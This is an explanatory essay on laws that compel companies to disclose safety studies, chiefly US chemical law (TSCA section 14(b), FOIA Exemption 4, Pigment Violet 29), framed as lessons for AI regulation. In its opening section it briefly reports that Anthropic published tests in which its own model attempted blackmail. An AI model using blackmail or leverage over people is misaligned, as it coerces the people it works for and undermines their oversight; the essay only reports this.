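# Laws that force companies to disclose safety studies, and what they offer AI regulation

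## Trade secrets, safety studies and the steps of disclosure

Safety disclosure laws require companies to hand over or publish what they have learned about the dangers of their products, even when they would rather keep it a business secret. In the United States and Europe, such laws cover industrial chemicals, pesticides, medicines, food and vehicles, among other goods. The laws differ in what they demand and from whom, but they all respond to the same problem. The company that makes a product usually knows the most about its dangers, because it chose the ingredients, ran the tests and receives the complaints. But disclosing bad news can lead to lost sales, lawsuits and tighter rules for the company, while most of the people who would benefit from the news are outside it.

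The painkiller Celebrex is an older example. According to *Access to Pharmaceutical Data at the FDA*, an article in *Law and Contemporary Problems*, twelve months of trial data showed no advantage for Celebrex over other drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had those data and, because of them, never let the company claim that the drug caused fewer ulcers. Doctors did not know about the twelve-month results. They had a published study that stopped at six months, which helped to build an enormous market for the drug.

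Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in a similar position, since they test models that nobody outside has seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Whether developers hold back safety research is a separate question, and the evidence is thinner. The clearest account concerns economic research. Four unnamed people told Wired magazine in 2025 that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied, in a statement also reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, that it had only expanded the team's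 scope. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times the same year that the company had grown cautious about papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. None of these accounts documents a finished safety study that a developer buried because the result was bad. The claim that developers do this is an inference from their incentives, and work can also go unpublished for innocent reasons, since papers take time to write and some findings would help attackers. Anthropic published tests in which its own model attempted blackmail, and drew hostile headlines for it. Outsiders are badly placed to settle the question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information.

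### What counts as a secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Confidential business information, or CBI, is the wider class of commercial information that a US agency may withhold from the public. It includes trade secrets as well as information such as sales figures, customer lists and, often, test results.

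A 1983 case largely answered whether a safety study counts as a trade secret. The Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, had asked the FDA for manufacturers' clinical data on intraocular lenses, the artificial lenses that surgeons implant in the eye. Until then, most courts had used a broad definition from a 1939 summary of American common law, under which nearly anything that gives a firm an edge over its competitors is a trade secret. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, rejected that definition for public records requests. According to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1983), the court limited the term to a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making goods, and required a direct relationship between the information and the productive process. Clinical results don't fit this definition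 because they describe what a lens does in a patient, not how to make one.

Later courts made much the same distinction. In cases collected in the Department of Justice's guide to public records law, they treated a drug's manufacturing process and the quantity of menthol in a particular brand of cigarettes as trade secrets, but not how an airbag performs or the common names of the inert ingredients in a pesticide.

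A company that wants to keep a safety study from the public therefore can't usually rely on trade secret protection. It has to argue that the study is confidential commercial information, and the 1983 court sent the lens case back to the trial judge to decide whether the data qualified as that.

### Exemption 4 and the Argus Leader case

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is obtained from a person and is "privileged or confidential".

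Safety reports can easily count as commercial information. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that nuclear safety reports were commercial, even though a nonprofit institute had submitted them, because disclosure could damage the fortunes of the institute's member power companies. The full court agreed on that point in 1992. In 2023 the court tightened the requirement a little, holding that the commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough on their own to make information commercial.

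The exemption covers only information "obtained from a person", which includes companies but not federal agencies, so safety test results that an agency produces itself can fall outside it. In 1969 a court held that the exemption did not cover the Veterans Administration's hearing aid test results, because the agency's staff had run the tests with government equipment and the manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids. The Department of Justice notes that when an agency merely summarises a company's data, the information still counts as obtained from a person, because the company is the source.

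The Act does not define "confidential". From 1974, under the D.C. Circuit's *National Parks* decision, courts generally asked whether release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that had submitted it. The D.C. Circuit loosened the test in 1992 for information that companies had volunteered, but kept it for information that they had to provide. It also read competitive harm narrowly, as harm from what rivals might do with the information, so embarrassment and customers' anger didn't count.

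The Supreme Court discarded this test in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release them. The department chose not to appeal, so a trade group for grocers, the Food Marketing Institute, intervened and appealed. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, which was private or secret, and that the dictionary definitions did not mention competitive harm. The Court held that information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually treats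 it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Under the old test, keeping a company's unwelcome toxicity result from the public required an explanation of how a competitor could use it to do the company substantial harm. Under *Argus Leader*, the company mainly has to show that it keeps such results private, which it presumably does. This is somewhat circular, because a firm that consistently hides its bad results has a stronger case for hiding the next one. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, argues that the decision has made it easier for firms to conceal damaging information from journalists and watchdog groups, though she also sees a way to limit the effect in two later appeal rulings.

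FOIA itself may set a limit, because an agency can now withhold a record only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. If that means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, as a federal appeals court in New York held in 2022, the requirement restores part of the old test. A trial court in California took the opposite view, that loss of privacy is itself the harm, in which case the requirement adds almost nothing. Justia's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) summarises the New York case, in which a science writer sought the records behind the accelerated approval of a drug for a neuromuscular disease. The agencies produced over 45,000 pages with some redactions, and even under its stricter reading, the court upheld the redactions.

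The government's assurance of privacy looks like a more promising route to making safety studies public. The Supreme Court left open whether a company needs such an assurance. But the Department of Justice advises agencies that information is no longer confidential if the agency told companies beforehand that it would publish it, and several trial courts have agreed. An agency can therefore weaken a future secrecy claim by stating clearly on the form that it will publish the information.

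An agency's notice that it will disclose documents has to be clear. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the passenger group Flyers Rights later asked for the documents the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had relied on when it cleared the plane to fly again. According to the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), the group argued that a company gives up any reasonable expectation of confidentiality if it hands over documents after an agency explicitly states that it will disclose them. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Tatel (2023), let the FAA withhold the documents because the agency had made no such statement to Boeing.

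Congress can also pass a statute that removes a kind of information from the exemption. It did this for many chemical safety studies in section 14(b) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals.

### Five steps from a study to its use

Even without a secrecy rule, the public might not learn what a company knows. The word "disclosure" covers five separate steps, and the process can fail at any of them: someone does a study, the company submits it to an agency, a decision or a statute lifts the secrecy, someone publishes the study, and someone uses it.

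Larkfield, an invented firm, sells a degreasing solvent to car repair garages. In a two-year study, rats breathe the vapour and some develop liver tumours.

**Doing the study.** Larkfield may never run a long animal study, because such studies are expensive. It could stop at a ninety-day test, which is too short for most tumours to appear. FOIA doesn't help, because it covers only records that an agency already holds. When a researcher asked for lost FBI test records from the Kennedy assassination, the D.C. Circuit refused to make the Bureau run the tests again. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order companies to test a chemical under TSCA, but someone at the agency must first suspect a problem and then issue the rule or order.

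**Submitting it.** Suppose Larkfield runs the study after all. The report is on the company's server, where FOIA doesn't apply. EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* lists the ways a study can reach the agency: under a rule that calls for existing studies, as a notice of substantial risk, in response to a testing order, or with the notice that a company files before it makes a new chemical. The solvent isn't new, EPA has not ordered tests, and no rule names it, so only the notice of substantial risk could apply. Larkfield's toxicologists conclude that these tumours arise in rats by a mechanism that people don't share, so the company files nothing, and nobody outside it can check whether they are right.

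**Lifting the secrecy.** If Larkfield were more cautious, it would send the report in but make a confidentiality claim for the solvent's chemical name. A confidentiality claim is a company's assertion that the agency must not release certain information. If the claim stood, the public could read about liver tumours from a substance with a vague generic name, but a garage owner could not tell whether it was the solvent they use.

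**Publication.** If EPA rejects the claim, the report is no longer secret, but the rejection does not itself publish it. EPA posts many submissions on ChemView, its public database, and says that most submissions without CBI are available on request at its Chemical Libraries in Washington. A mechanic in Ohio would have to know that Larkfield's report exists before asking for it there.

**Using it.** Suppose the whole report is now online, as 900 scanned pages. A toxicologist could judge whether the tumours matter for people. A trade union could demand better ventilation, a state regulator could set an exposure limit, and a competitor with a safer solvent would have good reason to publicise the result. But if none of them finds and understands the report, the mechanics will go on breathing the vapour. Even without publication, a confidential submission can do some good if the regulator has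 the staff and the power to act. The FDA used the Celebrex data to refuse a marketing claim while doctors did not know about the data.

The main precedents act on different parts of this chain. The table gives the basic duty under each; most of them have exceptions.

| Regime | Who must disclose | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial chemicals (TSCA) | Companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals | Health and safety studies; evidence of substantial risk | EPA | With the notice for a new chemical, or when a rule or order requires it; evidence of substantial risk immediately |
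| US pesticides | Companies that seek or hold a registration | Safety tests; later evidence of harm | EPA | Tests with the application; evidence of harm as it emerges |
| US clinical trials (FDAAA 801) | The trial's sponsor or a designated investigator | Summary results | ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register | Generally within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome |
| EU clinical trials | Companies that apply to market a medicine | Full clinical study reports | A public EU database | Within 30 days of the end of the authorisation procedure |
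| EU food safety | Companies that apply for authorisation, and their laboratories | Notice of each study; then the study itself | The European Food Safety Authority, which publishes it | Notice before the study starts; the study with the application |
| US vehicles (early-warning data) | Vehicle and tyre makers | Counts of deaths, injuries, claims and complaints | NHTSA, the road safety agency | Every quarter |

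## What counts as a safety study under US chemical law

Section 14(b) of TSCA grew out of a dispute about pesticides. In 1972 Congress rewrote the pesticide law and told EPA to make the data behind each registration public within thirty days of approving the product. The same law barred EPA from publishing trade secrets, but left open whether a toxicity study could be one. A lot of money depended on the answer, because EPA could use one company's studies to assess a competitor's product, with compensation for the first company, only if the studies were not trade secrets. A manufacturer whose toxicity studies qualified as trade secrets could therefore keep them from the public and stop rivals from relying on them.

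*TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure* (Duvall and Franz, 2012) gives an industry account of how Congress came to address the confidentiality of safety studies in TSCA. Duvall was a lawyer in private practice, and Franz worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association. In March 1976 EPA's General Counsel concluded that companies' test data on hazards were not confidential, although a pesticide's secret formula could be. EPA began telling companies that it would release their studies, and several of them sued. Congress was drafting TSCA at the time. Environmental groups had testified that the draft bill would let companies claim that safety studies of industrial chemicals were confidential too, and in May 1976 a new House bill included a clause to prevent this. The House committee said that health and safety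 information "is not entitled to confidential treatment", and that this would be true even without the clause.

### The text of section 14(b)

Under the general rule in Section 14(a), EPA must not disclose information that falls under FOIA's Exemption 4 if the company has properly claimed confidentiality. Section 14(b)(2) exempts safety studies from that rule. In the current U.S. Code, the exemption covers any health and safety study "submitted under this chapter", meaning under TSCA, if the chemical is on the market on the day of disclosure, or if TSCA requires companies to test it or to notify EPA before they make it. Studies of a substance that a company has only tried out in its own laboratory generally stay protected. Studies of a new chemical lose that protection once the company has to notify EPA, even if the company hasn't sold any yet.

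The section also covers information that EPA has "otherwise obtained" from a health and safety study of such a chemical, so a table of results loses protection even if it reaches EPA without the full report. This part of the text does not repeat the words "submitted under", a difference that later mattered for Pigment Violet 29.

These provisions are worded as permission. Section 14(a) "does not prohibit" the disclosure of these studies, and the D.C. Circuit has held that TSCA contains no general duty to publish. But under section 14(b)(5), EPA cannot cite Exemption 4 to refuse a FOIA request for a study that has lost its protection. The *Argus Leader* test therefore doesn't help a chemical company here, even if it has consistently kept its bad results private.

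There are two exceptions. EPA may not disclose information that reveals how a company makes or processes a chemical. In 2016, Congress amended TSCA to specify that formulas, "including molecular structures", can reveal this. EPA also may not disclose the proportions of a mixture. If Larkfield, the invented solvent maker, sold a blend of three solvents, EPA could publish a rat study of the blend but not the fact that one solvent makes up 60 percent of it. The House committee wrote in 1976 that EPA could still list a mixture's ingredients in order of quantity. Duvall and Franz point out that the committee also meant to protect the "specific formulation of a mixture", which they read as covering the names of secret ingredients as well as the percentages.

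Many documents contain both protected and unprotected information. Under section 14(b)(1), the protected information in these documents keeps its protection. In practice, EPA or the company has to black out the protected parts and can release the rest.

### The study and the document

Under TSCA, a health and safety study is "any study of any effect" that a chemical or mixture has on people's health or the environment. The definition expressly includes "underlying information", epidemiological studies, studies of workers' exposure, toxicological, clinical and ecological studies, and any test that a company performs under the Act. EPA's regulations, in eCFR's *§ 720.3 Definitions*, go further. Besides cancer tests and algal growth tests, they count measurements of a chemical's boiling point or its solubility in water, because such properties help predict where the chemical will go. They also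 count any data that "bear on the effects of a chemical substance", even if the data don't come from a formal study.

Monitoring data are less certain to count. The regulations list them as an example of a safety study only when they have been aggregated and analysed to measure exposure. A factory's unanalysed air readings might therefore fall outside the definition, although the sentence about data that bear on a chemical's effects could still cover them.

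The words "underlying information" matter most to an outside scientist. A summary might report that a chemical had no effect on rats' fertility at a given dose. The underlying information includes a record of each rat's weight, whether it mated, how many pups it had and what a pathologist found in its organs. Without those records, nobody else can redo the statistics or notice if the company left some animals out.

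It was less clear whether a "study" also includes everything else in the report. In June 2023, EPA issued a rule on secrecy claims, *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023). For the purposes of that rule, the definition of a study excludes the name and address of the submitting company, the name of the laboratory if it belongs to or is closely affiliated with that company, plans for developing or marketing the product, and financial data such as costs. Companies can therefore claim these details as confidential.

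The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) challenged the exclusions in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that a study is the whole document that a company submits. It first cited Merriam-Webster, which defines "study" both as a careful examination and as the published report of one. EDF added that Congress had written only two exceptions into section 14(b)(2), for processes and for the proportions of mixtures, and that EPA had no authority to create more. It also argued that the missing details would make it harder for the public to judge how reliable a study is and how people might come into contact with the chemical.

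The court ruled for EPA on this point in December 2024. Judge Edwards, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), relied mainly on the statutory definition, which describes a study by its subject, the effects of a chemical. He concluded that the study is the evaluation of those effects and the data behind it, so a marketing plan in the same file is not part of it. He answered EDF's point about the two exceptions in the same way. Congress needed an exception to protect formulas and similar details because they are part of an evaluation, he reasoned, but a company's name never was. Edwards also noted that EPA had excluded company names and financial figures since the early 1980s, and that Congress left the substance of the relevant provision unchanged when it overhauled section 14 in 2016.

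He also argued that EDF's reading would make the rule on mixed documents redundant, because section 14(b)(2) already protects processes and proportions inside a study. This argument seems weaker, because the rule also covers documents that aren't studies. For example, a company's notice about a new chemical might combine secret sales plans with a general description of its manufacturing process, and EPA may release that description under section 14(b)(3). The rule would apply to that notice whichever side was right about studies. But the argument from the definition doesn't depend on this one.

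In the same case, the court struck down a part of EPA's rule that trade associations for the chemical and petrochemical industries had challenged separately. Under that part, a chemical's secret name could lose its protection because an importer further down the supply chain, who knew only the chemical's code number, had not claimed secrecy for the name.

The ruling on the definition will be hard for a later EPA to undo, because the court adopted it as the best reading of the statute rather than simply deferring to the agency. The public seems to lose little in practice, except perhaps the ability to see whether a company tested its own product, which can matter a good deal. But the exclusion covers only laboratories that belong to the company or are closely affiliated with it, so a reader who finds the laboratory's name blacked out can guess that the company did the testing itself. Larkfield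 could hide its own name, its laboratory's name and its sales forecasts, but not its methods or the liver findings for each rat.

### The chemical's name

The dispute over the chemical's own name matters much more. If a generic name hid the identity of Larkfield's solvent, garage owners would not know what the chemical was. A doctor treating a mechanic with liver disease could not tell whether the patient had breathed the substance in the study, and a toxicologist could not look up other studies of it. Steve Owens, then head of chemical safety at EPA, said in 2011 that a study without the chemical's name was "completely useless to the public".

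EPA argues that Congress wrote specific exceptions into section 14(b) and did not include names among them. It set out this argument in 2010, when it began to challenge companies' claims more actively. Its regulations, as still in force in June 2026, state that "Chemical identity is always part of a health and safety study".

The industry replies that a name can reveal the manufacturing process. EPA accepts this for some substances, such as certain polymers and complex reaction products. Chemists often name these after their starting materials, so a competitor can learn part of the process from the name. The exception for processes already covers such cases.

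Duvall and Franz want to protect many more names than that. They argue that a chemical's identity can be among a company's most valuable secrets, and that companies often cannot patent it. Competitors who see a name in a published study can learn that the substance is worth making. This matters most for catalysts and for intermediates, which are chemicals that manufacturers use up in making something else, because competitors may not be able to detect them in the finished product. The commercial harm is plausible, but a competitor who learns that a chemical is valuable may still not know how to make it, and the exception covers only information that discloses a process.

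To protect the other names, Duvall and Franz have to show that section 14(b) requires disclosure of only the health information in a study and leaves its commercial secrets under the general rule in section 14(a). Their best evidence is a different part of TSCA. When a company notifies EPA of a new chemical, EPA announces it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but identifies it only by a generic class unless the public interest requires something more specific. They think it would make no sense for Congress to keep the chemical's name out of the announcement and then require EPA to release it with the study. They also list five other laws, passed between 1972 and 1986, that required disclosure of health information about chemicals while protecting secret identities.

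The other laws can support either side. Some protect chemical identities explicitly, which suggests that Congress knew how to do so when it wanted to. The 2016 amendment fits EPA's reading better, because Congress added molecular structures to the exception only where they disclose a process. That limit would be pointless if every secret name were already protected. The 2024 ruling did not decide the question, but Edwards treated a chemical's formula as part of an evaluation of its effects. The identity of the substance the rats breathed seems at least as much a part of that evaluation.

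Under a compromise EPA adopted in 1983, a company could keep a new chemical's name secret if readers did not need it to interpret the study. A sufficiently descriptive generic name helped the company show this. In August 2023, EPA removed the section of its rules that had contained the compromise, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller notes.

Duvall and Franz tested the value of generic names on Toxline, a database of toxicology research. For one chemical that EPA had taken off its confidential list, they searched for the exact name and the registry number and found no studies. A search for "salicylaldehyde", the key word in its generic name, found 279 studies of related substances. For new chemicals, which few people have studied, a search by family can find research that a search by exact name misses. But a chemist who knew the exact name could work out the family and run the same search,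 while someone with only the family name couldn't identify the exact chemical. Generic names can help toxicologists judge whether a result is plausible, but they are of little use to people who want to know what they are breathing.

### Pigment Violet 29

Pigment Violet 29 is used mostly to make other pigments, and also to color inks, paints, coatings and plastics. In December 2016 EPA chose it as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate under the amended TSCA. Much of the evidence was in Europe, where companies must provide safety data to register a chemical, but they keep the full reports and the public sees only summaries. EPA (2019) told the chairman of a House committee that it had found no US company with copies of the full studies, so it had asked the European owners to provide them voluntarily and had let the owners claim confidentiality.

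In November 2018 EPA published a draft evaluation concluding that the pigment posed no unreasonable risk. The draft relied on 24 studies that the companies had claimed were entirely confidential, and the public could read only summaries. Environmental groups and public health experts objected that section 14(b) did not allow this. EPA replied in the same letter to the House committee that the section covers only studies "submitted under" TSCA, and that these companies had provided theirs voluntarily. It added that the draft had been wrong to describe the studies as confidential under TSCA.

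EDF and other groups answered in *Continued Withholding of Pigment Violet 29 Health and Safety Studies* (2019). They argued that the companies had submitted the studies under TSCA in any ordinary sense, because EPA had asked for them for a TSCA evaluation. They also pointed to the words "otherwise obtained", arguing that even if the reports themselves fell outside the section, EPA had clearly obtained information from safety studies of a chemical on the market. This second argument is difficult to answer, but in 2021 EPA still maintained that section 14 did not govern the studies. On EPA's view, a company can avoid section 14(b) by volunteering a study before EPA demands it.

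The owners had financial reasons to resist disclosure. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019), who argued for more protection of companies' studies, wrote that a growing number of countries require safety data before a chemical can be sold. A company that owns a study can charge others to use it, and in their view the study loses this value once EPA posts the whole report online. Many studies also have several owners, whose contracts forbid them to share the report unless the law requires it. Bergeson and colleagues suggested that EPA could instead open reading rooms where people could read a study but not copy it, and warned that owners would otherwise stop volunteering studies. EDF answered that EPA could order US manufacturers and importers to produce the data, and that section 14(b) would plainly apply to the results.

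EPA had meanwhile asked the companies to justify their claims, and the companies dropped most of them. In March 2019 EPA released the 24 studies. Fifteen had no redactions and nine had some, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Releases 24 Study Reports Used to Develop the Draft Risk Evaluation* (2019).

These numbers make the release look more complete than it was. Ten of the studies, apparently among the fifteen, appeared only as summaries in one ten-page document from the manufacturer, BASF. EPA also withheld all but about 100 of the 430 pages of the most important study, a 2013 test of reproduction and development in rats. EPA had used this study to calculate whether workers' exposure was safe. The missing pages contained the observations of individual animals, which are the kind of underlying information that TSCA's definition includes.

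The withheld pages do not seem to have contained unfavourable findings. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, examined seventeen of the studies in its *Review of (Some of) the Recently Released BASF Pigment Violet 29 Studies* (2019). Its assessments matched the European summaries, apart from a trivial difference over the lethal dose in one mouse study. The group thought the ten summarised studies contained enough detail to assess, but it could not analyse the redacted rat study independently.

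EPA had given its outside peer reviewers the complete reports. According to The National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA SACC Meeting Minutes and Final Report* (2019), the reviewers agreed that the redactions did not materially affect the draft's description of the risk, and that the rat study's summary statistics were consistent with the data on individual animals.

The same reviewers were much more critical of the draft's conclusion. Denison, in *Peer reviewers confirm EPA has failed*, quotes their finding that the evidence was "not sufficiently robust" to support it. Denison worked for EDF, which had criticised the draft from the beginning, but the passages he quotes are specific. The reviewers found no acceptable study of animals inhaling the pigment, doubted the measurements of its solubility, and wanted more detail about workplace air.

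To get some of the missing evidence, EPA ordered companies in February 2020 to measure the pigment's solubility and the amount of breathable dust in a workplace. In October it published a revised draft that reversed the original conclusion, and in January 2021 its final evaluation found unreasonable risks to workers from ten of the fourteen uses it had examined. EPA's page *Final Risk Evaluation for C.I. Pigment Violet 29* attributes the finding to lung damage from inhaling the pigment over a long period. The pigment makers' trade association objected that EPA had disregarded or discounted valid air measurements from a study that followed the agreed plan, according to Coatings World's *Final PV29 Risk Evaluation Produces Mixed Conclusions* (2021).

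There is little evidence that the release of the studies caused this reversal, although it came first. On the day EPA announced the release, it stated that the studies did not change its proposed finding (EPA 2019). The clearest effect of the release was that EPA re-evaluated several of the human health studies and published its reviewers' notes on their quality, as shown in its response to comments, *Summary of External Peer Review and Public Comments and Disposition* (2021). In the same document, EPA attributes the new test orders to uncertainties about solubility and workers' exposure that the peer reviewers and public commenters had raised.

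Before the release, some of those commenters had complained about missing data, and EDF and Safer Chemicals Healthy Families, a coalition of campaign groups, had told EPA to use its legal powers to collect more. The peer reviewers would have had the full studies whether or not EPA published them. The release may have added some pressure, because it prompted EPA to reopen the comment period. But the peer reviewers, who noticed which studies were missing, and EPA's power to order new ones probably contributed much more to the change of conclusion.

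## Who must prove that information is secret

Section 14(b) denies protection to most safety studies of chemicals on the market, but companies still kept many of those studies confidential for decades. They could do this because a confidentiality claim stood until EPA challenged it. Often a company only had to tick a box on a form, without explaining why the information should be secret. According to EPA's *Public Information and Confidentiality Regulations* (1994), the agency protected any information a company had claimed as confidential until it needed to disclose that information, for example to answer a FOIA request. EPA did not have to decide whether the claim was valid until then.

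Challenging a claim took much more work than making one. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) lists the usual steps. EPA asked the company to substantiate its claim with written reasons and evidence, then reviewed the answer. If the claim looked unjustified, EPA asked the company to agree to release the information. If the company refused, EPA staff had to persuade the agency's lawyers to issue a formal denial, send it by certified mail, and wait thirty days in case the company went to court. This work gave busy officials good reason to leave a doubtful claim alone, as did the risk of criminal penalties for wrongly releasing confidential information. A company faced no criminal penalties for making a false claim.

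Suppose that Larkfield, the invented solvent maker, had sent its rat study to EPA in 1988 and claimed it as confidential. The liver findings would not have qualified for protection, and a FOIA request might have made EPA review the claim. But people outside the agency would have had trouble finding out that the study existed, because EPA did not reveal which information companies had claimed as confidential.

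The secrecy hindered other parts of government too. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act*, a 1994 report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA gave companies' data the same protection as "secret" national security information. Staff could discuss the data only in secure areas, had to lock up their meeting notes, and had to erase their computers' memories afterwards. Most EPA offices did not know what data the chemicals programme held, and other federal agencies asked for little because they would have had to take the same precautions. State regulators generally could not see the data, but Illinois obtained some in a trial with the companies' cooperation. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the state's regulators used the toxicity results to decide which substances to cover in emergency plans, and found companies that had reported information to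 EPA but not to the state.

### The Hampshire study

In 1990 EPA began to review some of the confidentiality claims in its files. It also commissioned a consultancy, Hampshire Research Associates, to study how companies used such claims. Hampshire's 1992 report drew on EPA's internal databases and on records of submissions from 1979 to 1990. Denison, whose employer EDF wanted more disclosure, gives the fullest summary of the report. GAO's 1994 account confirms the results of EPA's challenges to confidentiality claims, but only Denison gives the percentages of submissions that contained them.

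Companies claimed that information was secret in more than 20 percent of health and safety studies, more than 25 percent of notices of substantial risk, and about half of the records of adverse reactions that EPA requested. They withheld the chemical's name in 80 percent of the notices with such claims. Denison treats all these claims as violations of section 14(b). That goes too far, because the section lets companies keep manufacturing processes and the proportions of mixtures secret even when they appear in a study, and the percentages seem not to distinguish between withholding one such detail and withholding everything.

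The increase in secrecy claims is harder to excuse. Companies made them on 15 to 18 percent of their notices of substantial risk between 1983 and 1985, and on 48 percent by 1990. Hampshire thought companies had learned that unjustified claims had few consequences. That seems likely, but the number of notices was also growing, from fewer than fifteen a year before 1983, so the later ones may have come from different companies or concerned more sensitive products.

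EPA's challenges are better evidence that many secrecy claims were weak. Between September 1990 and May 1991, the agency reviewed 351 health and safety studies and challenged the claims on 77 of them. According to GAO, the company amended its claim in all 77 cases. By September 1992, companies had withdrawn or amended more than 600 claims after EPA's inquiries.

These results do not show what share of all claims was invalid. If EPA picked the weakest claims, its success rate would be high. Denison says EPA challenged every claim on the submissions it selected, which would make the sample more representative, but GAO's figures do not show how many of the other 274 studies had claims. Some companies may also have given up a defensible claim because defending it would have cost more than the secret was worth. Still, if many of these claims had protected valuable secrets, at least a few companies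 would probably have refused to give them up.

One company reported a substantial risk but withheld both its own name and the chemical's. When EPA asked why, the company replied that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" until it had done more research. The company may well have been sincere, since a single odd result can turn out to be wrong, but its reason had nothing to do with competitors. Another company submitted a draft study of workers exposed to certain chemicals for long periods. It claimed that the names of the company, the union, the plants and the chemicals were confidential, although it had already given the study to the union. It dropped every claim after talking to EPA.

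All twelve commentators from the chemical industry who responded to the report were sceptical. They argued that Congress had wanted TSCA to give EPA the facts it needed to regulate chemicals, not to supply other organisations with data. This argument is hard to reconcile with section 14(b). But most accepted Hampshire's basic finding that companies made improper claims, and some were willing to let claims expire unless the company justified them again.

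### Fourteen challenges a year

In November 1994 EPA proposed rules based on these findings. A senior manager would have to sign every confidentiality claim under the main TSCA programmes, because junior staff often did not know how other parts of the company were handling confidentiality. A company that wanted to hide the name of a marketed chemical in a safety study would also have to give its reasons when it made the claim. EPA argued that this would save work for both sides, because companies already had to think about their reasons before making a claim, and EPA's staff had to telephone the company each time they considered one. It estimated that a response would take a company 3.3 hours on average, including the time to read the rule. EPA put off setting a general expiry date for TSCA claims until it had better evidence that the public needed the older information.

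Other countries already required more from companies. GAO's auditors visited Sweden and Germany, where manufacturers had to submit evidence that disclosure would harm their business, and Canada, which required a less detailed justification. In 1994, GAO suggested that Congress require companies to substantiate every secrecy claim, limit how long a claim could last without a new justification, and set penalties for false claims.

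Congress did not act on these suggestions for more than twenty years, and EPA dropped most of its own plan. When GAO reviewed the subject again in 2005, it found only modest changes, such as a requirement that companies give reasons up front for keeping a plant's location secret. The official responsible for challenging claims told GAO that EPA challenged about fourteen a year. EPA chose claims on safety studies of chemicals in current use, because it considered these the most important, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. EPA had no data on how many of the remaining claims were unjustified and no money to find out.

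In 2009, EPA still did not challenge most confidentiality claims, according to GAO testimony to a House subcommittee (Stephenson, 2009, *Chemical Regulation*). About 95 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals contained some information that the companies claimed was confidential.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Many of the same companies made almost no secrecy claims under another law. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires factories to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release into the environment or send away as waste. EPA publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1988, according to Denison's summary of Hampshire, companies made 23 secrecy claims on more than 70,000 forms, about one for every 3,000.

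Hampshire identified five differences between the rules for the Inventory and those for TSCA. A company that reports to the Inventory has to submit its reasons with any claim of secrecy. A senior official has to certify the claim, and a false claim can bring civil or criminal penalties. The company can keep only the identity of a chemical secret, so it can't hide how much it released. EPA has to make each form available with any withheld item clearly marked.

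These rules do not explain the whole difference. An Inventory form usually concerns a familiar chemical that a factory already handles, while a notice about a new chemical can reveal a product that no competitor has heard of. Industry representatives told EPA that a new chemical's name alone could show rivals where a company's research was heading. Companies made secrecy claims on more than 90 percent of their notices about new chemicals, but comparing that figure with the Inventory's is weak evidence of the rules' effect.

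Hampshire also made a fairer comparison, using nearly identical data that companies had submitted under both laws. GAO reports that companies were far more likely to claim confidentiality for these data under TSCA. Some claimed it for information that was already public in the Inventory. The kind of data can't explain the gap in confidentiality claims, so the rules, or the habits that formed around them, must have had a considerable effect.

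It is less clear which of the five rules mattered most. Center for Progressive Reform's *EPA's Lax Confidential Business Information Policy*, a post by a longtime critic of that policy, emphasises that Hampshire found the most abuse in programmes that required no justification. The history of new-chemical notices gives this view some support. Until 1982, EPA required companies to substantiate their claims when they submitted these notices, and about 70 percent of notices claimed the chemical's name as confidential. After EPA dropped the requirement, the figure rose to 92 percent by 1990. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since claims on notices of substantial risk rose in the same years without this policy change. Companies also claimed most names even when they had to give reasons, so substantiation probably discourages careless claims much more than claims about products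 that companies really want to hide.

### EPA's 2010 review

In 2010 EPA began to enforce section 14(b) more seriously, without a change in the law. In January it announced that it would reject claims that a chemical's name was secret in a notice of substantial risk if the name was already in the public part of the TSCA Inventory, the national list of chemicals on the market. In May it extended the policy to names in all safety studies under TSCA, subject to section 14(b)'s exceptions for processes and mixtures.

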